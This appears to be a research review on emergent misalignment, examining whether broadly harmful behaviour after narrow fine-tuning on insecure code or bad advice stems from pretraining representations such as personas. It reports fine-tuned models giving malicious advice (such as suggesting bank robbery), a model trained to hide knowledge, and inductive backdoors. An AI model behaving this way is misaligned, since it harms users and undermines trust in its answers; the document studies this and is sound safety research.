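# Pretraining representations as a source of unexpected out-of-domain behaviour in foundation models

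## What the hypothesis claims

After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security holes, the model also began to give malicious advice about everyday life. None of the examples dealt with everyday life. One hypothesis is that the advice came from what the model had learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training.

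The effect is now called emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and found that other training data can also cause it. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o gave a user who needed money fast a list of suggestions that began with robbing a bank. Training on secure code does not have this effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that insecure code does not have it either when the prompts present the code as teaching material, so the insecure code cannot be the whole cause.

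### Pretraining and the stages after it

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Their examples were BERT and GPT-3, which are language models, and CLIP, which combines language with images. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, and "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished and needs adaptation before it does a particular job.

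Pretraining mostly needs no human labels, because the data already contain the answers. BERT learned to fill in a missing word from the words around it, while GPT-3 and the chat models that followed learned to predict the next word from the words before it. Learning to do this over a very large body of text teaches the network a great deal, since a good guess at the next word of a court judgment or a villain's speech depends on knowing something about courts or villains. What the network learns takes the form of representations, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something and that later computation can use. Researchers can often describe a representation as a direction. The activity at a given layer is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. Moving that point in one direction makes the output more sarcastic, for instance.

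A base model is a model that has had only pretraining. It continues text and makes a poor assistant, so developers give it instruction training to make it helpful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. In this training, the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and often from ratings of its own answers. Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction training is broad fine-tuning, while training on the insecure-code dataset is narrow because it covers one kind of task. The starting model is the model just before the fine-tuning under study. In most experiments on emergent misalignment, it has already had instruction training.

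### Beyond which data?

Behaviour is out of domain when it occurs on inputs of a kind absent from a given training stage, and failing to name the stage often causes confusion. For example, advice for a bored person is outside a dataset of Python exercises but well within the pretraining data of any chat model, which will have included many pages of such advice, some of it bad. Most of the research deals with behaviour like this, which is out of domain only for the fine-tuning data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment, applies a strict distinction. It sorts test questions by subject, sets aside those on the subject of the fine-tuning, and leaves the behaviour that the fine-tuning targeted out of the overall score.

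A much stronger claim would be that a model behaves systematically on a subject that was also missing from its pretraining data. The model could not then have learned the behaviour directly in pretraining, so the hypothesis would require representations formed on other subjects to carry over to the new one. Clear cases are hard to establish. Bommasani and colleagues point to GPT-3's ability to take up a task from only a description in the prompt, which nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated. But web text is full of instructions followed by worked examples, so the pretraining data may still have contained plenty of material for learning this ability.

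### What researchers expected in 2020

Evidence from before chat models suggested that fine-tuning would change a model little outside the fine-tuning domain. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) took a 12-layer BERT pretrained on books and English Wikipedia. They fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another and, separately, to find the answer to a question in a passage. They then measured how far its internal activity had moved from the original model's on different kinds of text.

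Merchant and colleagues took each model's activity at 5,000 word positions, computed the cosine similarity of every pair (the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers), and correlated the two models' tables of similarities. A correlation near 1 means that both models arrange the words in the same way. The upper layers had clearly diverged from the original on text from the fine-tuning task, but had stayed much closer to it on random Wikipedia sentences. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning was "a conservative process".

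Their out-of-domain text was Wikipedia, which BERT had already trained on, so the result covers only inputs outside the fine-tuning data, not inputs outside the pretraining data. The measure also compares only the arrangement of internal activity, so it can miss a shift that is the same everywhere. Suppose that all the original activity vectors have length r, and that fine-tuning adds the same vector, of length a, at every position, at right angles to all of them. A similarity of s then becomes (s + a²/r²) / (1 + a²/r²). This is linear in s, so the correlation between the two tables stays at exactly 1, even though the tone of every answer may have changed. Fine-tuning can therefore look conservative on this measure and still change behaviour broadly.

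The idea that the pretrained model persists beneath fine-tuning has lasted longer. *TuCo* (2025) reviews experiments that translated prompts into languages the fine-tuning data had presumably not covered. The models recovered some abilities typical of pretrained models and also became more prone to harmful output. If the pretrained model persists, unfamiliar inputs should bring back its behaviour regardless of the fine-tuning data. Emergent misalignment fits this idea less easily, because behaviour on unfamiliar inputs changes after fine-tuning on insecure code but not after fine-tuning on secure code.

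### Presence, use and origin

The pretraining-origin hypothesis is the claim that out-of-domain behaviour comes from representations formed in pretraining. Wang and colleagues give the version nearest to it. In their account a model may learn many personas in pretraining, that is, characters with typical traits that it can imitate because it had to predict text by or about them. Fine-tuning on bad answers then amplifies a persona that would give bad answers, since doing so lowers the training error, and the rest of that persona's habits come along with it. (The persona selection model extends this idea to later training as a whole.)

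An account of this kind bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Presence is the claim that the representation exists before the later training begins. Wang and colleagues tested it with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activity down into many directions, or features, which often match recognisable concepts. They trained the autoencoder on the GPT-4o base model's activity on pretraining documents, and only then applied it to the fine-tuned versions. One of its 2.1 million features responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and this feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. Since the autoencoder learned its features from the base model, the bad fine-tuning data can hardly have created this one.

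Use is the claim that the behaviour depends on the representation. It needs separate evidence because a feature may become more active only as a by-product. The standard test is steering, in which researchers add or remove a direction in the model's activity while it runs and see how the behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues made the original GPT-4o misaligned by adding the direction for dubious characters, and reduced the misalignment in the misaligned versions by subtracting it.

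Origin is the claim that the representation exists because of what the pretraining data contained. Testing this requires changing the data, because inspecting a single finished model cannot settle it. The ideal test compares twin models, which have the same architecture and training compute but different pretraining data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, using synthetic tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned variant. As the share of the misaligned variant in pretraining increased, misalignment on the hardest task spread more widely to other tasks. Relative to the change on the hardest task itself, the spread rose from about 0.20 to about 0.37. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), however, found no such pattern in four language models with different pretraining mixes, one of them filtered and another enriched with text meant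 to promote alignment. All four became misaligned after each of three narrow fine-tunings, and no mix did consistently better than the rest. This counts against one idea of which text produces the representation, but other text, such as ordinary fiction about villains, could still be the source.

The usual experiments can show that a structure was present before fine-tuning without showing that it came from pretraining. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed that one can predict before fine-tuning which prompts will draw the worst answers afterwards. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the average activity that the fine-tuning prompts produce in the starting model. The closer the test prompt was to that average, the more evil another model rated the answer after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73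 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, while the starting models' own answers showed almost no such pattern. Li and colleagues call these starting models "base models", but five of the six have "Instruct" or "IT" (instruction-tuned) in their names. The geometry that predicted the outcome may therefore come from pretraining, instruction training, or both.

Instruction training seems to add features of its own. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of concepts for both models but gives each concept a separate direction in each model. If a concept's direction in the base model shrinks to zero, the concept appears to belong only to the chat model. The earlier form of the tool overcounted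 such concepts because its training penalty could push a direction to zero even when the base model's activity contained the concept. With a corrected version, they still found features specific to the chat model, including several for refusing requests and one that responds when a user states something false. If a researcher fine-tunes a chat model further, finding such features in it beforehand therefore doesn't show that they came from pretraining.

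The opposite mistake is also possible. Minder and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now responds to different inputs. They also think there is still no conclusive evidence for the common view that fine-tuning mainly repurposes abilities the model already has. Training the feature dictionary on the base model, as Wang and colleagues did, can show that a concept was present before fine-tuning, but it doesn't settle where the concept came from.

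### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative is that the later training creates the representation. If so, the direction behind the behaviour should be missing from the base model, and different bad datasets should tend to produce different directions. Li and colleagues did find different directions in Olmo, an open model. The direction from training on bad medical advice closely matched the one for bad financial advice (an average cosine similarity of 0.77) but had almost no similarity to the one for insecure code (−0.04). However, the datasets could equally have amplified different directions that already existed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the crosscoder to find directions that change during narrow fine-tuning, and in ten test models the method isolated directions that caused the new behaviour. This doesn't settle the question either, because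 a direction that changed during fine-tuning may have existed before it.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues instead that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the earlier safety training, so the base model's tendencies resurface. If so, the misaligned model should resemble the base model. Giordani compared the base, instruction-trained and misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, on a reply in which the assistant wishes it could kill people who threaten it. The base and misaligned versions gave the reply similarly high probabilities, and the instruction-trained version gave it a much lower one. This resemblance does little to distinguish the two explanations, because weakened safety training and a stronger malicious persona would both raise that probability. Giordani does not present the analysis as definitive causal proof.

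If erosion is the explanation, bad data should not misalign a model that never had safety training, since it has none to lose. Wang and colleagues ran their fine-tuning experiments on such a version of GPT-4o, which had learned to answer every query, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. This is evidence against the view that the bad data merely remove refusals. It counts less against a looser version of erosion, because this model had still learned to act as a helpful assistant, and that might erode as well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the related possibility that catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when training moves on to different data, accounts for part of the effect. But if forgetting were the whole explanation, fine-tuning on secure code should do the same damage, and it does none. Erosion is also only partly a rival to the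 pretraining hypothesis, because the behaviour that resurfaces would itself come from pretraining. The two explanations differ on whether the bad data amplify something from pretraining or only remove what suppressed it.

Part of the spread may depend more on the format of a prompt than on anything like a character. Li and colleagues rewrote the same bad content in two formats, as a request for advice and as a function to complete. When the test questions were in ordinary chat form, the code format produced less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5 per cent. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) measured the average shift that fine-tuning causes in the representations of the training prompts, then added that shift to the original model's representations of quite different prompts. This alone produced significantly more misalignment than adding a random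 vector. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly influenced the result, and suggested that part of the effect may be an artefact. Format does not seem to explain all of the misalignment, however, because roughly half of it remained in Li and colleagues' experiments when the training and test prompts had different formats.

The obvious objection to a study claiming that a subject was absent from pretraining is that the subject was present after all. Ordinary learning would then explain the behaviour, with no need for representations to carry over from other subjects. If so, the model should do better where the data contains traces of the subject (near-copies, translations, or the same material under another name) and worse as the filtering gets stricter. This explanation is hard to rule out for most commercial models because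 outsiders cannot search their pretraining data.

The last rival explanation is that the architecture, or even random starting weights, would be enough to produce the behaviour without anything learned in pretraining. Merchant and colleagues trained a small classifier to read linguistic properties off BERT's internal activity, then did the same with a BERT whose weights were random. The score fell only from 97.5 to 83.9 out of 100 for parts of speech, but from 79.5 to 39.0 for semantic relations between words. A network without any pretraining can thus appear to represent a good deal, so a finding that a model represents some property should be compared with this baseline. The equivalent control for behaviour is to give the same fine-tuning to a network with random weights. This would reveal little about chat models, because 6,000 coding examples could not teach such a network to write a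 coherent sentence. The test is fair only for small models, where the fine-tuning data can teach the whole task from scratch.

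## Theories of why pretraining would decide how later training spreads

Pretraining can shape out-of-domain behaviour only if some mechanism lets training on one kind of input change the answers to another. In some theories, this mechanism depends on geometry, meaning which inputs share features or gradients. In another, it depends on the characters that a language model learned to imitate.

### Shared features

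The geometric mechanism appears even in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model scores possible answers to a request. It turns each request-answer pair x into a list of features φ(x), and the score is the weighted sum f(x) = w·φ(x). Pretraining fixes the features, and fine-tuning changes only the weights w.

Fine-tuning now has to raise the score of x by 1, so the change in the weights, Δw, must satisfy Δw·φ(x) = 1. Many changes do. But any part of Δw at right angles to φ(x) makes the change larger without affecting the score of x, so the smallest change points along φ(x):

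Δw = φ(x) / |φ(x)|²

The score of any other pair x' then changes by

Δw·φ(x') = φ(x)·φ(x') / |φ(x)|²

Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds this smallest change by default because each of its steps is a multiple of φ(x).

For example, let the first feature stand for code and the second for harmful intent. Let x be a coding request answered with insecure code, and x' a request for advice answered maliciously, with φ(x') = (0,1). If pretraining has led the model to represent insecure code as both code and harmful, then φ(x) = (1,1), and fine-tuning on x raises the score of the malicious advice by 1/2. The score does not change if a different pretraining has led the model to represent insecure code only as code, with φ(x) = (1,0). Both models fit the fine-tuning example perfectly, so we cannot tell from that example which of them will give malicious advice.

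### From features to gradients

Fine-tuning a real network changes its features as well as its final-layer weights. For small changes, the same calculation works if φ(x) is replaced by the gradient g(x), which lists how fast the output on x changes as each weight in the network changes. Raising the output on x by 1 with the smallest possible change to the weights shifts the output on x' by about g(x)·g(x') / |g(x)|². Theorists call the product g(x)·g(x') the neural tangent kernel.

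Gradients depend on the current weights, and therefore on pretraining. They also depend on the architecture, and the gradients of different inputs overlap even in a network with random weights. So the calculation shows that the starting model determines how the effects of fine-tuning spread, but not how much of this comes from the pretraining data.

*Follow the Gradient* measures these overlaps in language models by comparing the gradients of coding examples with those of harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a Qwen model, a randomly chosen insecure example overlapped more with the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure one 60.4 per cent of the time. In a Mistral model the figure was 86.5 per cent, and chance would give 50. Both models had already been trained on insecure code, however, so that training may have created some of the overlap.

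Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured the overlap in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training, by calculating how far the first training step would raise the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions relative to aligned ones. A step on insecure code raised it more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material in 69 per cent of the groups of test prompts. However, the difference was only about 7 per cent of what both steps had in common, and a step on harmless chat overlapped with misaligned answers more than either (cosine 0.023, against 0.019 for insecure code).

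The first training step predicted which test prompts would shift most after up to 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but it mostly identified prompts that shift easily under any training. After the full training, the teaching version in fact gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5 to 8.0 per cent) than the ordinary insecure version (1.8 to 5.2 per cent). Gradient overlap was therefore much better at predicting where this model's behaviour would change than whether the change would be harmful.

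The formula also suggests why Li and colleagues could predict the worst answers from a prompt's distance to the average training prompt. If every training example contributes equally to the weight update, the total change on x' depends on the product of φ(x') with the sum of the training features, which points in the same direction as their average. Li and colleagues used the activity at one layer in place of gradients, so the formula matches their method only approximately. Their distance measure stopped working when they only paraphrased a question or added random tokens, although such edits could change the answers considerably.

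### A lower bound on spillover

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that some spread is unavoidable under certain conditions. They define spillover as half the average squared change in a model's outputs over a chosen population of test inputs, so harmless changes count as much as harmful ones.

Their argument has three steps. First, the gradients of the fine-tuning examples span a space of possible weight changes, which they call the fine-tuning tangent space. As long as the weights move only a little, gradient descent stays close to this space. Second, they define the tangent-space overlap, γ, by finding the direction in this space that affects the test population least. Moving the weights by one unit in that direction changes the test outputs by an average squared amount of γ², so any other direction in the space changes them at least as much. Third,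 the weights have to move some minimum distance to fit the examples. If r is the list of errors on the examples before training, and σ is the most that a unit change in the weights can change the outputs on those examples, this distance is at least about |r|/σ. Multiplying the distance by the effect per unit gives

spillover ≥ c (γ|r| / σ)²

where c is a constant.

In the example above, with φ(x) = (1,1), γ² is 1/2, |r| is 1 and σ is √2. The bracket squared is then 1/4, which equals the square of the 0.5 change found earlier. With φ(x) = (1,0), both γ and the bound are zero.

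Keeping the weights close to their starting values therefore does not prevent spillover if the model still has to fit the examples. Awasthi and colleagues checked this in small artificial models, the largest of which had a single attention layer. They pretrained each model on two populations of inputs, changed the labels of a few inputs from the first, fine-tuned the model on those inputs, and measured the change on the second population. Spillover rose with the number of directions the two populations shared. Penalising weight movement reduced it substantially, but spillover remained large when the populations shared many directions.

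Awasthi and colleagues also found that spillover could grow as the second population moved further away in input space, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues because the two studies used different kinds of distance. Awasthi and colleagues spread the second population out more widely around the same centre, which makes its input vectors longer without shifting the directions they tend to point in. In the linear formula, doubling the length of φ(x') doubles the change. Li and colleagues used cosine distance, which ignores length.

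The bound is weakest when there are many training examples and few test questions, which is the case that matters most here. Because γ comes from the least effective direction, a single direction with no effect on the test inputs makes it zero, and each added example can add such a direction. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on 6,000 examples and had eight main test questions. If each example and each question had a single output, the questions could constrain at most eight of 6,000 directions, so γ would be zero. Large spillover would still be possible, but the theorem would not guarantee any.

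### Old features or new ones

Treating the gradients as fixed also leaves out how a model learns new features. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of learning in diagonal linear networks, where each input coordinate is multiplied by two weights in turn and its coefficient is their product. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if pretraining has made the first weight large, fine-tuning can change that coordinate's coefficient quickly.

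After pretraining, Anguita and colleagues keep the first layer, reset the second to a chosen size and fine-tune until the network fits the new data perfectly. When there are few examples, many sets of coefficients fit. They prove that fine-tuning ends at the set with the lowest total penalty, and that the penalty on each coordinate can depend on its coefficient from pretraining. In one limiting case, the total penalty is the sum of b²/|a| over the coordinates, where a is the old coefficient and b the new one, so a new coefficient of a given size adds less penalty on a coordinate that pretraining used heavily.

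Suppose pretraining left two coordinates with coefficients of 4 and 1. In the fine-tuning data the two always occur together, and their new coefficients must add up to 1. The penalty is lowest when these are 0.8 and 0.2. A later input that contains only the first coordinate therefore gives an output of 0.8. The same fine-tuning data would have led to an output of 0.2 if pretraining had left coefficients of 1 and 4.

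Whether the network behaves like this depends on its initialisation, the size of its weights before training. If all the weights start very large, or the second layer is reset to a large value, the penalty becomes a plain sum of squares and both coordinates get 0.5, regardless of pretraining. If the second layer starts much larger than the first and is then reset to a small value, fine-tuning favours solutions that use few coordinates, again regardless of pretraining. Between these extremes, a network can reuse old features and refine them, but Anguita and colleagues prove that it can't do both fully.

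The relative size of the two layers does not affect which function the network learns in pretraining. Two networks could therefore have the same pretraining data and behave identically after pretraining, yet the same fine-tuning could spread differently in each. The pretraining data alone would then not decide the outcome, which limits the hypothesis's claim about origin.

Anguita and colleagues also tested their predictions on a ResNet, an image-recognition network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in a standard image collection and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Shrinking the early layers before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts. They measured accuracy on the new classes, not spread to unrelated inputs.

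### Where language models break the assumptions

Awasthi and colleagues assume a squared-error objective that training can reduce to zero. Language models instead learn by raising the probability of the next token (a word or part of a word), and no finite set of weights gives any token a probability of exactly 1. Training can therefore keep pushing the weights in the same direction long after the model has learned the examples.

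The theorem also requires far fewer fine-tuning outputs than weights. Even a small set of examples can break this requirement, because a language model produces a score for every entry in its vocabulary at every position. If 6,000 answers average 100 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, the model produces 60 billion outputs, nearly twice the number of weights in a 32-billion-weight model. Many of those outputs will rise and fall together, which breaks the theorem's further assumption that the examples' gradients are clearly independent.

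The optimizer also matters, because developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the update need not lie in the space spanned by the gradients. The theory of diagonal networks is even further from practice. It leaves out nonlinearity and interactions between coordinates, and it sets the network's output to zero before fine-tuning, whereas a chat model starts fine-tuning with all its existing behaviour.

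The geometric account may still hold for language models, since small weight changes may have roughly linear effects. But its proofs don't apply to these models, and Awasthi and colleagues call for a detailed study of real fine-tuning. The account also doesn't explain why insecure code and malicious advice would share a direction.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), writing for the AI company Anthropic, offer an explanation based on personas, an idea they credit to several earlier authors. They propose that a model learns personas during pretraining, which can be real people, fictional characters or AI systems. Later training refines the model's picture of one of them, the Assistant, whose responses the user reads. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the product behaves.

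Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond to the request that way. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. Somebody who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such responses should make the Assistant more malicious. The same reasoning applies to harmless examples. Training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to say that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

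One strict version of the theory treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, in which each example is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before fine-tuning the model gives a 1 per cent probability to the Assistant being malicious, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a malicious character is twice as likely as an ordinary one to give each insecure answer. Each example then doubles the odds, so ten examples multiply them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to 1,024 to 99, or a probability of about 91 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code for a class, both characters would be equally likely to supply it, and the probability would stay at 1 per cent however many examples there were.

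In this calculation, pretraining determines which characters are available, how common they are, and what each tends to write. A third character, a careless programmer, might have a prior probability of 10 per cent and be just as likely as the malicious character to write insecure code. After the same ten examples, the careless programmer would have a probability of about 90 per cent and the malicious character about 9 per cent. Whether training on insecure code makes a model malicious or sloppy would therefore depend on how pretraining text portrays the people who write such code.

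Some of the evidence that Marks and colleagues cite comes from training without demonstrations. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Information about a character had changed the model's behaviour in much the same way as examples of that behaviour would. Wang and colleagues mention a similar result for a good trait, where training on one set of facts can make a model more truthful about unrelated ones.

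There is also evidence that the characters are present early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits extracted early in pretraining can still steer the finished chat model. But this doesn't show that fine-tuning works through the same directions.

### What the persona selection model leaves open

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The main open question is whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour, and they describe a range of answers. At one end, the language model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. At the other, the language model has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant, a view nicknamed "shoggoth" after a fictional monster. In between, later training may create a simple mechanism that switches between characters to serve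 a goal that none of them has.

A model trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics illustrates the switching mechanism. It might learn to simulate a character who lies, or it might switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The user gets a false impression either way, but in the second case no character is dishonest, and studying the Assistant's personality would not reveal the problem.

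To Marks and colleagues, the strict Bayesian version already looks too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless task and a request for help with a mass poisoning. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the side for the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and on the other side 1 per cent of the time. Its base model usually gave the two results about equal odds. Training meant to shape the Assistant had also changed the text predicted for the user, which a change in the Assistant's character alone would not explain. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, but also that the language model may have acquired preferences of its own.

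It is also unclear how much later training only selects from what the model learned in pretraining. Small pretrained models seem to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, whereas language models struggle to learn codes that are rare in pretraining data. Representations reused from pretraining may also be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, current methods would find too many reused representations and make the theory look better than it is. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer later training could allow more new behaviour, although they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful in 2025, when such training grew substantially.

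### Persona-model collapse

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the selected character will be. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart, whereas selection in its simplest form should leave the other characters intact.

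The experiment used two GPT models and two Qwen models, each in its original form, after training on secure code, and after training on insecure code. Each version answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values in the role of 100 different people, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. It answered each item ten times per role, on a scale from 0 to 5.

GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5, the ends of the scale, in 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 per cent after insecure code. The consistency of repeated answers, which Costa and Vicente measure as the inverse of the average spread between repetitions, fell by an average of 60 per cent after secure code and 75 per cent after insecure code. Fine-tuning on either kind of code therefore accounts for most of the loss, and only the remainder can be specific to harmful data.

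General loss of ability does not seem to explain the pattern. None of the four models became detectably worse on a broad test of knowledge after insecure-code training, and GPT-4o made no errors in 300 trials of a simple task that required the same answer format. But training on secure code harmed Qwen3, lowering its average alignment score from 93.1 to 82.1 out of 100 and its coherence score from 98.8 to 45.6. This weakens the case for ruling out forgetting on the grounds that secure code does no damage, at least for this model and training recipe.

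Costa and Vicente also recorded Qwen3's internal activity for 1,000 character descriptions and calculated the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and n if it is spread equally over n directions. Shifting every character towards malice by the same amount would leave it unchanged. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5 per cent lower than in the original model, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by only about half a percentage point, and each was run only once.

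These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only swaps one intact character for another. They don't show that the model has lost its repertoire of characters, because a malicious or sarcastic Assistant might play a tour guide as a caricature and choose extreme answers for that reason. Costa and Vicente accept that selection and collapse can occur together, and that selection may involve more than a uniform shift.

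One of their comparisons bears directly on which character training selects. When they told the original models to play a toxic character, scores for care and fairness fell. In the models trained on insecure code, these scores stayed high when no role was given. If training selected a villain, it was a different kind from the one these prompts produce.

### Predictions that separate the theories

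The geometric and selection accounts are partly compatible. In the Bayesian example, each insecure answer adds the same amount to the log odds, just as repeated training steps could add to the weight of a single feature for malice. The persona selection model can therefore be read as a claim about which features insecure code shares with other inputs. The two accounts differ most clearly over inputs that share gradients but have no character in common, where only the geometric account predicts that fine-tuning will spread from one to another.

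The geometric account also predicts that harm decreases with distance from the training data, whereas a model whose whole character had changed would do harm wherever that character would. To compare the two, Li and colleagues instructed the original models to act evil. Across four models, the correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.08 with the instruction and −0.75 after insecure-code training. They conclude that the training does not simply install a general evil persona. In one of the four models, Olmo, however, the correlations were nearly equal, at −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after training.

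Only the theory of diagonal networks predicts that the same fine-tuning can spread differently in two models that were pretrained on the same data and behave identically afterwards. It attributes the difference to the relative size of the layers' weights at the start of pretraining. Testing this would require pretraining such a pair and giving both models the same narrow fine-tuning.

Selection predicts that bad advice will cause more misalignment when it covers several subjects, because that is stronger evidence of malice than bad advice on one subject, which could come from ignorance. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more misalignment than the summed weight changes from separate training runs would explain. A purely linear theory cannot account for this excess when the subjects have little overlap. The result comes from a single model with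 14 billion weights, and other nonlinear effects could also produce it.

If fine-tuning causes collapse, it should also damage characters unrelated to the Assistant. Costa and Vicente propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in each role, then testing it on new roles and new questions. If the Assistant still became harmful while other characters, such as the tour guide, answered as before, that would show that selection can occur without collapse.

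## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour elsewhere

Most of these theories try to explain the same few experiments, in which researchers train a finished model on a narrow dataset and then ask it about something else. Some of the results are hard to explain without knowledge from pretraining. But the models compared in each experiment share the same pretraining, so the experiments give only indirect evidence about what pretraining contributed.

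### Insecure code and bad advice

According to Wang and colleagues, Betley and colleagues adapted their insecure-code examples from an earlier dataset by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). The usual test for misalignment uses eight open-ended prompts unrelated to code, such as a user saying they are bored. A fine-tuned model may answer the same prompt well one time and maliciously the next, so researchers sample many answers and use another language model to score them. *An Emergent Mirage*, for instance, samples 50 answers per prompt and counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

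The control in which insecure code is requested for teaching matters more for the pretraining hypothesis than the secure-code control. Like the original dataset, it trains a model to write insecure code, and only the apparent intention differs. A model can respond to that difference only if it represents something about intentions. However, the control does not work in every model, as Nadaf's results for Qwen showed.

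The size of the effect varies widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it worse on all six alignment benchmarks used in the paper. The paper also tested open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, training each one twice with different random seeds. It put models that became significantly misaligned in only one run in a separate category. It cites earlier work that found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code.

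Bad advice tends to cause more misalignment than insecure code. Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, from law to car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers to them. All eight subjects caused similar amounts of misalignment, and each caused more than insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found the effect in a Qwen model with only 3 billion weights. They trained separate copies on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Between 26.8 and 34.5 per cent of the copies' answers to 168 prompts on other subjects were misaligned.

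The change appears mainly in answers to harmless questions. *An Emergent Mirage* used StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests, to test models trained on risky financial advice and found no strong sign of misalignment. A model that had merely lost its refusals should have complied with the harmful requests and answered harmless questions normally.

Fine-tuning may cause broad misalignment even when the training data isn't bad. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* paired chemistry questions from a public forum with either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answer. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, although the lowest-voted answers caused more. The secure-code control therefore doesn't show that good answers are always safe to train on.

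### Harmless data with strong associations

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) later found similar effects with data unrelated to harm. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asked for a bird species and the model gave a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. In unrelated conversations, the model then behaved as if it were living in that century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. When they trained GPT-4.1 on the former German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, it behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. They repeated some of their experiments on open models, so these effects are not limited to GPT-4.1.

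Associations from pretraining are a natural explanation. A list of bird names contains no information about the telegraph, so the model must have learned about it earlier. Old books are an obvious source of the link between the two, because they contain both. On this reading, fine-tuning indicates which period to adopt, and the model then draws on what it learned about that period in pretraining.

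Another of their experiments gives some evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen a broader concept inside the model than the one the training data directly illustrates. A model trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Sparse autoencoder features related to Israel in general became more active, but features for Israeli food did not.

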